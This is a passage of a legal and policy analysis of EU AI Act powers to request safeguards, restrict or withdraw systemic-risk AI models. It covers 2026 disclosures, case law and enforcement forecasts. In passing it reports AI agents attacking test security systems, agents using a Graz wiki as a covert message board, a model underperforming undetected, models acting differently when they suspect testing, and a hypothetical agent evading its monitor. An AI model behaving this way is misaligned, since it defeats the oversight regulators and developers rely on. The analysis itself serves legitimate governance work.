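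In all these documents, the company still reached a conclusion. OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic rated its risk low. A company that released a model after writing that it could not establish whether the risk was below its limit would be in a weaker legal position than either of them.

### What a disclosure does for each power

The table assumes a model with systemic risk that is already on the EU market.

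| Power | Threshold | Is a disclosure enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | The information is necessary to assess compliance | Yes, though the Commission does not need one |
| Expert alert (Article 90) | The panel has reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level | Only if it describes a specific danger; a general alignment doubt is not enough |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | To investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the information gathered is insufficient; the AI Board must be consulted | Yes, for investigating a systemic risk |
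| Safeguards (Article 93(1)(b)) | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern | No; it can only prompt the evaluation |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93(1)(c)) | "Necessary and appropriate", on the free-standing reading | Rarely; it helps if the danger is specific and milder measures would fail |
| Interim ban (Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation) | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and a provisional finding of a breach | No, but it can support the finding of a breach |
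| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, or obstruction | No; it can be evidence of a breach and is irrelevant to obstruction |

So far, the Commission has used only the power in the first row. Its November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, so doubt about safeguards seems to have been one reason it sent them.

A disclosure can also lead to an evaluation by the second route, a compliance evaluation. The Commission can use this route when the information it has gathered under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, so a blog post alone does not meet the condition. But the Commission could use Article 91 to ask the company to show that its monitor works. If the company replies that it has no reliable way to measure this, the condition is met.

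A developer's disclosure does little by itself to let the European Commission require safeguards, because Article 93 requires an evaluation first. The evaluation could be short, though, since the developer would already have told the evaluators where to look.

A restriction does not have that condition. If a company wrote that its model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, that users can get past its filters, and that it has no fix, the Commission could argue from the day it read the statement that a restriction was necessary. The company would be admitting a known danger rather than a doubt. Known weaknesses also appear in ordinary documents. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without the extra safeguards in customers' versions, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. The Commission can use a finding like that directly, whereas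 a doubt mostly helps it decide what to investigate.

### Whether releasing a model in doubt breaks the rules

The harsher powers depend heavily on whether the company has broken a duty. Article 55 does not prohibit releasing a model whose risk is unknown, and a company can meet all four of the article's duties and still be unsure about the risk.

Whether a developer's admitted uncertainty can trigger the powers depends on how the uncertainty arose and what the developer did about it. If the developer is unsure because it skipped a test that its competitors run routinely, it has probably breached the testing duty, and its admission proves the gap in its testing. If it ran every available test, got an unclear result and then treated the model as dangerous, it has probably complied. The case is harder if it ran the tests, got an unclear result and released the model with the same safeguards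 as its previous one. The duty to mitigate covers *possible* risks, so the Commission could argue that the unclear result required more safeguards. That seems right where the possible harm is severe. For a minor harm, the developer could fairly answer that its existing safeguards were enough whether or not the risk was real.

The Code is stricter. Samwald and colleagues wrote that signatories will often need at least state-of-the-art measures unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A company that cannot rule out a dangerous capability therefore cannot rely on a less advanced method.

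The Code's rule on proceeding is stricter still. A signatory may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and the steps for holding a model back apply whenever the risks "are not determined to be acceptable". That wording covers a company that reaches no conclusion as well as one that finds the risk too high. On the natural reading, a signatory therefore breaks the Code if it releases a model while stating that it cannot tell whether the risk is within its limit.

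The company could reply that a determination is a decision, and that boards often decide on incomplete evidence. The Code partly supports this, because it requires a safety margin to allow for uncertainty. But a margin has to be added to an estimate. In the earlier example, a trial result of 30% plus 11 points for known gaps came to 41%, just over the limit of 40%. If the company had written that the true figure could be anything above 30%, no margin could have shown that it was under 40%. The company could still determine that the risk was acceptable by assuming that the model was over the limit and showing that its safeguards were strong enough for that case. OpenAI did roughly this in August, when it tightened its controls on Astra before it knew whether the model was over the threshold.

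Breaking the Code is not the same as breaking the Act, and the Commission must prove a breach of the Act before it can fine anyone for it. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Baustahlgewebe* (1998), a cartel case, that the Commission has the burden of proving an infringement. Any remaining doubt therefore benefits the company, unlike in a dispute over whether its model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

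A signatory's admission would be more useful to the Commission in an emergency, because an interim order needs only a provisional finding of a breach. A company that wrote "we cannot establish this" and released the model the same week has supplied much of the evidence for that finding. The Commission would still need evidence about the model to show urgency and a risk of serious damage.

### The company's best defence

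A company in this position should argue that it did make a determination, and that it took into account the doubt the Commission is quoting. OpenAI's September documents contain most of what this defence needs. Reading Astra's reasoning is only one of several layers of protection. OpenAI reports that when testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for Sol. It also tested whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the July break-in at Hugging Face. Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

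Anthropic could point to its own practice of adjusting its risk ratings and safeguards to account for uncertainty. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty. For Opus 5.5, it temporarily widened its safety margin against attempts to bypass its filters. This is close to how companies are meant to handle uncertainty under the Code.

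The company can add that the Commission and the AI Board accepted a Code in which signatories recognise that understanding and ensuring the safety of these models "remains an evolving challenge". Having accepted that wording, the Commission can hardly treat every admission of uncertainty as a failure. If the duty required certainty, no company could release a model with systemic risk, and the legislators clearly expected such models to be on the market.

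Proportionality gives the company another argument, specifically against withdrawal. If the Commission withdrew Astra, many customers would go back to Sol or switch to a competitor's model. According to OpenAI's figures, Sol is easier to monitor but much more likely to behave in ways that monitoring is meant to catch. The Commission would have to show that the models customers switched to were safer, and the company's own comparison would be the first evidence before the court.

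The defence's weak point is its reliance on tests. OpenAI found that Astra can underperform undetected when told to, so a score of zero on attacks is strong evidence only if Astra did not recognise that it was being tested. Anthropic's behavioural scores have the same weakness, because its models often behaved differently when they suspected a test. These findings don't show that the models are dangerous, but they make it hard for a company to object if the AI Office wants to run its own tests with access to the model's internal workings.

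### How far precaution can support the Commission

EU courts have often had to decide how much evidence a regulator needs before it restricts a product. Their main reference is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), which the General Court decided in 2002. In 1998 the Council had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in feed to make animals grow faster, because resistant bacteria might pass from livestock to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the evidence did not show an immediate risk. Pfizer, the manufacturer, argued that the Council had based the ban on a guess.

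The court upheld the ban. It held that an authority does not have to wait until the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully proven, but cannot act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture that no scientific data support. The authority must first carry out as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and the data available at the time must support its concern. It may depart from its experts' advice if it gives scientific reasons, and it may decide how much risk society should accept, as long as it does not demand zero risk.

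Later judgments filled in the middle ground:

- In *Artegodan* (2002), which concerned slimming drugs, the General Court held that an authority withdrawing a medicine need not resolve the scientific uncertainty. It does need solid and convincing evidence that reasonably raises doubts about the medicine's safety or efficacy. The court annulled the withdrawals, partly because the Commission had relied on changed medical opinion without new data.
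- In *Gowan* (2010), the Court of Justice upheld tight limits on fenarimol, a fungicide suspected of disrupting hormones, although scientists were still developing the tests for that effect. It held that inconclusive studies can justify restrictions if real harm remains likely should the risk materialise.
- In *BASF Agro* (2018), the General Court annulled restrictions on the insecticide fipronil because the Commission had not assessed what the restrictions would cost.
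- In *Bayer CropScience* (2021), on insecticides that may harm bees, the Court of Justice held that an authority acting on precaution cannot be expected to complete an exhaustive risk assessment first.

*Gowan* is the closest parallel to an AI model that nobody can test properly. The lack of a good test did not protect the manufacturer, but the Commission also relied on evidence of the fungicide's toxic effects.

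These cases distinguish fairly clearly between the three kinds of doubt in the 2026 disclosures. OpenAI's doubt about capability was based on several days of strong results, which would count as data. The monitoring finding would also count, at least as evidence that the model can evade a monitor. A doubt about alignment that applies equally to every advanced model ("it might be hiding something") is close to the conjecture that the court rejected in *Pfizer*. If the Commission restricted one company's model on that basis, it would be demanding zero risk from that company alone.

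The figures on evaluation awareness are an intermediate case. They bear on whether the tests are reliable, not on whether the model is harmful, so on their own they justify a better test. If evaluators then found that a model behaved well in obvious tests but broke its restrictions in disguised ones, the Commission would have the kind of further evidence it had in *Gowan*.

These cases also come from a different kind of law, under which feed additives, pesticides and medicines need official approval before sale and their makers have to show that they are safe. A provider needs no approval to release an AI model. Precaution can influence how a court reads open phrases such as "serious and substantiated concern" or "necessary and appropriate", but it cannot remove a condition that the legislators wrote into the article, such as the evaluation before a request for safeguards.

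### One provider from disclosure to fine

Orsund is an invented company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion. It has signed the Code and sells an agent that runs code for its customers. Its framework requires a monitor to stop at least 90% of the model's attempts when staff tell it to break out of a test environment. In tests before the launch, the monitor stops 38 of 40 attempts, or 95%. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere between about 83% and 99%. Orsund writes in its Model Report that it "cannot establish" that the monitor meets the 90% requirement, and releases the agent because network restrictions provide a second barrier.

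The AI Office reads the report and sends an information request for the logs of the 40 attempts, the tests of the network restrictions and the reasons for proceeding. Orsund admits that it did not calculate the combined risk and that it stopped at 40 attempts because the launch date was fixed. The scientific panel could also send an alert if it learned of this, because there is a specific danger of agents leaving a customer's systems and attacking others.

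After consulting the AI Board, the AI Office gets access and makes 1,000 attempts of its own. If the monitor stops 960 of them (96%), the true rate is almost certainly above 90%. That resolves the doubt, so the Commission has no basis for requesting safeguards on this point. Orsund will have spent some weeks cooperating because of its admission, and will have a better test result than it could produce itself.

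Suppose instead that the monitor stops only 820 of the 1,000 attempts, and that in 30 of the 180 it misses (3% of all attempts), the agent also gets past the network restrictions and reaches simulated outside servers. Anyone can check the evaluators' logs, and the serious and substantiated concern now comes from an evaluation. The Commission tells Orsund that it intends to request safeguards and gives it 10 working days to respond.

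Orsund could use a structured dialogue to offer a commitment, such as limiting code execution to vetted customers until the monitor stops at least 90% of 1,000 new attempts. If the Commission made this commitment binding, the matter would probably end there. If Orsund refused to do anything, the Commission could request a restriction and fine Orsund if it ignored the request.

| Step | Time (assumed) |
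|---|---|
| Orsund answers the information request | 2 weeks |
| AI Board consultation and access to the model | 3 weeks |
| Testing | 4 weeks |
| Writing up the results | 1 week |
| Hearing before the request for safeguards | 2 weeks |
| **Total** | **12 weeks** |

The agent stays on sale throughout those weeks unless something changes. If a customer's agent broke out in the fifth week and shut down a hospital's records system, that would establish the urgency and risk of serious damage required for an interim order. The Commission could base the provisional finding of a breach on Orsund's own report, which records that the company had set a limit, knew it had not shown that the agent met the limit, and released the agent anyway.

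The same facts could support a fine of up to €60 million for the original release. The Commission would have to show at least negligence, and the admission is most damaging to Orsund on that point. Orsund was unsure because it chose to stop testing, when another 960 attempts would have taken a few days. A company that had run 1,000 attempts and was still unsure, because nobody knew how to build a more realistic test, would be much harder to fine.

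### Whether this punishes candour

Orsund's competitors could conclude from this case that they should report less. If Orsund had reported only that its monitor stopped 95% of attempts, the AI Office might never have looked further. If the AI Office inspected companies that reported honestly but not those that reported vaguely, reports would become vaguer over time.

The Act discourages developers from hiding uncertainty by fining them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, with the same maximum as the fine for a breach. If the AI Office asked Orsund how well the monitor worked, and Orsund replied "95%" without mentioning that this came from 40 attempts, the answer would be true but misleading. The company would risk a fine of up to €60 million for that answer alone, and internal emails about the small sample would make it hard to claim the omission was accidental. Twelve weeks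 of questions and tests would be a much smaller burden than that fine.

But the penalty is aimed at information that companies supply in response to requests, so it is doubtful whether it covers a blog post or system card that a company publishes voluntarily. A misleading Model Report would probably have to count as a breach of Article 55 instead. The Commission could close this gap by sending every provider of a systemic-risk model the same short request to list each risk that the company has been unable to establish is within its limit, and the tests behind each answer. A company could try to refuse under *Orkem*, on the ground that listing such a risk amounts to confessing a breach. The Commission would do better to ask for the test results and the dates of the decisions, which are facts rather than admissions.

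The penalty also does nothing about a company that avoids investigating its own models. OpenAI knew about Astra's reduced monitorability because its researchers had looked into it. A competitor that never looked would have nothing to disclose and could truthfully say it knew of no problem. The duty to use state-of-the-art tests is the only protection against this, and it works only if the AI Office compares companies. Once one provider has published a method for measuring whether a model can evade its monitors, the office can ask the others why they have not used it. The Code makes this easier for monitoring because it lists a model whose reasoning has become less legible to humans as an example of what belongs in a Model Report. A signatory that says nothing on the subject is therefore omitting one of the Code's own examples.

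Another problem is that specific admissions are more useful to a regulator than general ones, so a company's lawyers will prefer general ones. "Our monitor missed 18 of 100 attempts" gives the Commission a reason to evaluate the model, but "our testing has limits" is true of every developer. The Commission can weaken the lawyers' preference by treating specific disclosures as a reason for leniency and generic ones as a reason to ask for more detail. Article 101 leaves room for this, since the Commission must consider the nature and gravity of a breach when it sets a fine, and a company that reported its doubts early has usually done less harm than one that hid them.

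EU aviation law goes further in protecting disclosure. Under a 2014 regulation on reporting safety incidents, member states generally may not start proceedings over unintended breaches that they learn of only because someone reported them, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. The Code has a similar but more limited provision, in which signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". It has no equivalent statement about doubts expressed in a Model Report. The Commission could add one to its guidance without changing the law, but it could not sensibly promise to ignore what it reads in Model Reports, since they exist to tell the AI Office about risks.

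## How likely a restriction or withdrawal is

By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly used only one of its powers over models, the information request. A formal restriction or withdrawal in the next two years is possible but unlikely. It is much more likely that a company will change or hold back a model after pressure from Brussels, before the Commission has to order or request anything. The best available evidence for this is the record of European authorities that have used similar powers since 2023.

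### What the Commission had used by early December

The Commission has announced no formal step beyond the August requests and the November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The steps that Euronews described in October as an EU investigation of the two companies were information requests. On 9 November, according to ECO, Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as something the Commission could begin.

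| Power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Information request | Used in August and November |
| Expert alert | None announced |
| Evaluation | None announced |
| Binding commitments | None announced |
| Request for safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | None announced |
| Interim order | None announced |
| Proceedings for a fine | None announced |

Customers would notice a withdrawal within hours, so the lack of an announcement is good evidence that no model has been withdrawn. It is weaker evidence that no model has been evaluated, because the Commission has no duty to publish evaluations. The Commission must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, and the Board met on 18 November. Uuk's summary of that meeting mentions a review of technological developments but no planned evaluation, and the Board's next meeting is expected in early March. However, the Commission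 could have consulted the Board in writing or left the subject out of its public account of the meeting.

According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about the summer's incidents in which companies lost control of their models. The panel could issue a qualified alert if its members can identify a concrete risk.

By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). ENISA does not enforce the rules for models, so its results could prompt an evaluation under Article 92 but not replace one.

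The Commission has been slightly slower than it was under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The largest platforms' duties under the DSA began on 25 August 2023, and the Commission opened its first case, against X, 115 days later. By 25 November 2026, 115 days after its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August, it had opened no case against a model provider. A delay of a week or two means little, especially as a case about a model's dangers needs more technical evidence than a case about a website's advertising archive.

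### What the Commission has said it will do

The Commission's most explicit threat came on 11 September, after OpenAI confirmed that its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. At the daily press briefing, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that, where necessary, the Commission could restrict models, take them off the market or recall them "in extreme cases". Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents.

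Regnier was describing Article 93, but he added the condition of "extreme cases," which the article does not contain. His wording suggests that the Commission sees these measures as a last resort, even if the law allows it to use them earlier.

In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of the most advanced models and promised closer work on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The AI Act gives the Commission no general power to slow AI development. Members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions to the idea, and sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, as Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported.

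The Commission then joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The AI Act does not require the regulator to test a model before release, so the proposal would go beyond the Commission's existing powers. It would also take years to negotiate.

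Virkkunen has mostly defended the existing law. On 9 October, she told Reuters that the Act covers a model's whole lifecycle and can deal with rogue systems, as reported in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). The article says the information requests could lead to fines of up to 7% of turnover, but that is the maximum for prohibited AI practices, and the maximum for model providers is 3%. Five days later, in Dublin, she said the Commission stood "ready to take all necessary steps", according to Bot Mutiny.

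Her firmest statement came on 1 December, after a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers. She said providers may not continue to develop a model, place it on the market or use it if its systemic risk is not acceptable. She added that the Commission would fully use its enforcement powers to ensure this, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart.

This is almost exactly the rule in Measure 4.2 of the Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that signed it. The Act contains no such prohibition, and under the Code the company itself determines whether a risk is acceptable. To enforce the rule against Meta, which did not sign, the Commission would have to derive it from the duty to mitigate risks in Article 55. Her statement therefore makes the Commission more likely to challenge a company's reasoning, but does not commit it to taking a model off the market.

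### The call for the full sequence of powers

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain ask for much more in their November open letter to the European Council, which brings together the heads of state or government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with every further step, from evaluations to market removal and fines.

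The letter's case on evaluations is strong. The Commission can evaluate a systemic-risk model without suspecting a breach, and it could start with a model that has already been in the news. Ahead of the leaders' first session devoted to AI, Finland and Estonia called for an independent EU capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and an EU plan for responding to serious AI incidents. Hungary had proposed a team of evaluators with security clearance and national contact points for cases in which a provider loses control of a model, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție*.

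The case for removing a model was much weaker in November. The letter's signatories wrote that AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents, but at about the same time the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic which models had caused the incidents. A court would expect the Commission to know at least which models were responsible before it took one off the market.

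### How similar powers have worked

The DSA gives the Commission comparable powers over large platforms, including interim measures, binding commitments and fines. It came closest to suspending a product in the case of TikTok Lite, an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in spring 2024. The app rewarded users with points for watching videos and inviting friends, and TikTok had not assessed beforehand whether this could be addictive, especially for children. On 22 April, the Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards by interim order. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, so the Commission never had to issue the order. On 5 August, the Commission accepted a binding commitment from TikTok to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently.

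The case against X took much longer. The Commission opened it on 18 December 2023 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for breaches that included misleading blue checkmarks and a poor advertising archive. It had still not finished investigating illegal content on the platform, and it had not proposed suspending X in the meantime.

Other cases have moved at a similar pace. The Commission opened an investigation into Meta in April 2024 and took 31 months to reach a preliminary finding that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements, according to *Meta faces fines* (2026). In January 2026, the Commission opened a case over sexualised images made with X's chatbot Grok. It had not reached a decision by early December, although users had created and shared at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital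 Services Act*. She asks what to expect in more contested areas if regulators cannot enforce the law against such clearly illegal content. The risk from AI models is one of those areas, because the company and the regulator may disagree about whether a model is dangerous at all.

Italy's data protection authority has been far quicker. On 30 March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing the lack of a privacy notice, an age check and a legal basis for training. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users the next day and reopened it on 28 April, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of data for training. The authority did not fine OpenAI until December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

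In January 2025, the authority took only two days to act against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. On 28 January, it asked what personal data the company collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The authority found this entirely insufficient and blocked the processing of Italian users' data on 30 January. By then, the app had disappeared from the Italian versions of Apple's and Google's app stores.

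| Case | First formal step | Effect on the product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | Proceedings, 22 April 2024 | Suspended by TikTok after 2 days | Binding commitments after 105 days |
| X, transparency | Proceedings, 18 December 2023 | No suspension | €120 million fine after nearly 2 years |
| Meta, scam advertisements | Proceedings, April 2024 | No suspension | Preliminary findings after 31 months |
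| ChatGPT in Italy | Block, 30 March 2023 | Closed by OpenAI after 1 day | Reopened after 29 days; fine after almost 21 months |
| DeepSeek in Italy | Information request, 28 January 2025 | Gone from app stores after 1 day | Block after 2 days |

In the three quick cases, the authority could point to the lack of a risk assessment, a privacy notice or a serious answer, and did not have to prove that the product was dangerous. The closest equivalents under the AI Act would be cases where a provider had no risk assessment for a model already on sale or ignored an information request. A dispute over whether a provider's safeguards are good enough would be more like the cases against X and Meta.

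The legal powers also differ. The Italian authority issued binding orders, while under Article 93 of the AI Act the Commission can only make a request, backed by the threat of a fine. Under the DSA, the Commission can order interim measures once it has opened proceedings, and it can fine a platform that defies them. The AI Act allows such orders only before proceedings open and sets no express fine for defying them, which weakens the threat of interim measures that worked on TikTok.

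TikTok also had little to lose, because it gave up a promotional scheme in two countries and kept the app. A company asked to withdraw its best model would lose far more and have a stronger reason to go to court. The TikTok case is therefore a better guide to a partial restriction, such as switching off an agent's ability to run code for customers the provider has not vetted, than to a full withdrawal.

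### Pressure from Washington

Most of the companies the Commission would have to confront are American, and the US government has repeatedly treated EU digital rules as a trade dispute. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Eleven days after the fine against X, the US trade office threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming several, including Mistral, SAP and Capgemini. Mistral is Europe's leading model developer, and Capgemini leads the consortium that will help the AI Office test models. A week later, the State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

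So far, this pressure has delayed decisions more than it has prevented them. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Commission was holding up its decision on X during trade talks with Washington. That September, according to press reports, the Commission postponed a fine against Google over its advertising business after its own trade commissioner objected. It fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later, and eventually fined X too. A delay of a few months could make a measure against a dangerous model pointless, though it does little harm in an advertising case.

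The US midterm elections in November 2026 changed the situation somewhat. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, and the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, although it would take time.

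However, Congress has little control over the measures Washington has used against Europe, because the president can restrict visas and chip exports and start trade investigations without a new law. Trump's term runs until January 2029. The Commission may benefit more from American authorities examining the same companies. Virkkunen told ECO that several US states were investigating. If a state attorney general had already restricted a model, Washington would find it harder to call a similar European measure discriminatory.

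### Europe's dependence on the models

Withdrawing a leading model would hurt European users, probably quickly. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky estimated that after Italy blocked ChatGPT in early 2023, the output of Italian users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days. It then recovered, while more Italians turned to tools for getting around the block. Companies now depend on AI models far more than they did then, but they also have more models to choose from and can often switch within days or weeks.

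Virkkunen told Reuters that the most capable models come from the United States and China. Many European business leaders see this gap as the more urgent problem. In November, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists wrote to EU leaders that Europe had a fraction of its American and Chinese competitors' resources, and asked for a large AI budget and less red tape (IO+, *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget*, 2026). At the ministers' meeting on 1 December, Hungary called for an international safety agreement, while Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said Europe had to catch up in developing advanced models (UA.News, *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*).

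These positions are compatible. Finland and Estonia want both investment in European models and independent testing. But a government worried about falling behind is more likely to support an evaluation, which costs its companies nothing, than a withdrawal.

A model that can find flaws in software helps defenders as well as attackers. If the Commission withdrew such a model in the EU, European security teams would lose it, while attackers elsewhere could still use it against European networks. For cybersecurity risks, limiting the model to vetted customers makes more sense than withdrawing it.

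### Why the 2026 incidents did not lead to a withdrawal

In the summer's best-known incidents, the agents were still in testing and no customer was using them. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at that stage. Even if it does, cutting off customers in the EU would not stop an agent from escaping the company's own laboratory. Better containment would stop it. To get it, the Commission would have to evaluate the model and request safeguards, negotiate commitments, or bring a case over inadequate cybersecurity.

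The AI Office also has too few testers to evaluate many models at once, so in the near term it can probably build a strong technical case against at most one or two companies.

Companies sometimes make formal measures unnecessary by restricting themselves. OpenAI restricted its own work on Astra on 7 August, more than two weeks before the Commission sent its first information requests. According to UA.News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development of advanced AI. Such restraint may not last once a competitor takes the lead, but while it does, the Commission has less reason to intervene.

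Companies also keep products out of Europe. Google delayed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023 after questions from the Irish data protection authority, and launched it a month later. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable. The US government can also cut off access. Cornelißen cites the American blocks on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as an example of how quickly a model can become unavailable. He advises project managers to list a model's availability in the EU as a separate risk, with a low probability and, for agents, a high impact.

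The Commission is probably less likely than the provider or the US government to take an American model away from a European firm that builds on it. The provider and the US government could each do so with less preparation, and both have done it before.

### Estimates for 2027 and 2028

No forecasting platform or research group appears to have published a probability that the Commission will restrict or withdraw a model. Cornelißen comes closest, judging a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. The percentages below are judgements based on the record above, and another careful reader could reasonably halve or double most of them.

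| Step | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| More information requests | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| Evaluation of a systemic-risk model under Article 92 | 45% | 70% |
| Provider limits or delays a model in the EU after Commission pressure, without a formal measure | 40% | 60% |
| Proceedings for a fine against a model provider | 30% | 50% |
| Binding commitments | 10% | 25% |
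| Formal request for safeguards | 8% | 20% |
| Fine | 4% | 15% |
| Formal request to restrict a model | 3% | 8% |
| Interim order | 2% | 5% |
| Formal request to withdraw or recall a model | 1% | 3% |

Evaluations are among the more likely measures because the legal threshold is low, several governments want them, and the AI Office has already hired contractors to help. Outsiders may not hear about the first one.

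The estimate for fines is based largely on enforcement of the DSA. The Commission issued its first DSA fine a little over 27 months after the largest platforms' duties began. The same interval from 2 August 2026 ends in mid-November 2028, weeks before the end of the period in the table. A simple case could move faster. The most likely one is a misleading answer to an information request, because the Commission can compare the answer with the company's own records. Another possibility is a late incident report. Regnier refused to say when OpenAI had reported the use of the Graz wiki, and Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's managers reportedly knew of it weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. But the Commission would first have to show that the episode was a serious incident under the Act, and agents leaving messages on a wiki may not qualify.

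The 8% estimate for a restriction combines two routes. In the first, a model on sale in the EU causes or clearly threatens serious harm that the provider cannot quickly fix (perhaps a 25% chance over two years), the provider fails to limit the model itself (20%), and the Commission makes a formal request instead of settling (60%). Multiplying these gives 3%. In the second, the provider of a risky model ignores the Commission's questions (15%), as DeepSeek largely did in Italy, and the Commission requests a restriction (30%), which gives 4.5%. The total is 7.5%, and doubling any one of these guesses would raise it to at most 12%.

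The second route is slightly more likely than the first, even though public debate has concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies answer the Commission's letters and have a lot to lose in Europe. A smaller provider without staff or a representative in the EU might not answer, and a measure against it would carry less risk of American retaliation. If that provider had published its model's weights, a restriction would do little to reduce the risk from the model.

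### What would change the estimates

Serious harm in the EU from a model already on sale would change the estimates most. If an AI agent shut down a hospital network in Munich and the provider did not limit the model within days, a formal restriction would become more likely than not. Harm from a model still in testing would have less effect, because of the dispute over whether the rules cover such models.

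Other events would make formal measures more likely:

- The scientific panel issues a qualified alert that names a model and a specific danger.
- A provider refuses the Commission access to a model, or other evidence contradicts its answers to the November questions.
- An evaluation shows that a company's safeguards fail much more often than its Model Report claims.
- American authorities restrict a model first.

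A trade agreement in which the EU promised restraint in enforcing its digital rules would make formal measures less likely, and so would new American sanctions against European officials. Further amendments to the AI Act could narrow the powers themselves, although the July 2026 amendments left them unchanged. If companies let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories and acted on the findings, the AI Office would have less need to request safeguards. But the evaluators might also find problems that the companies would rather not fix, which would give the Commission the evidence it now lacks.
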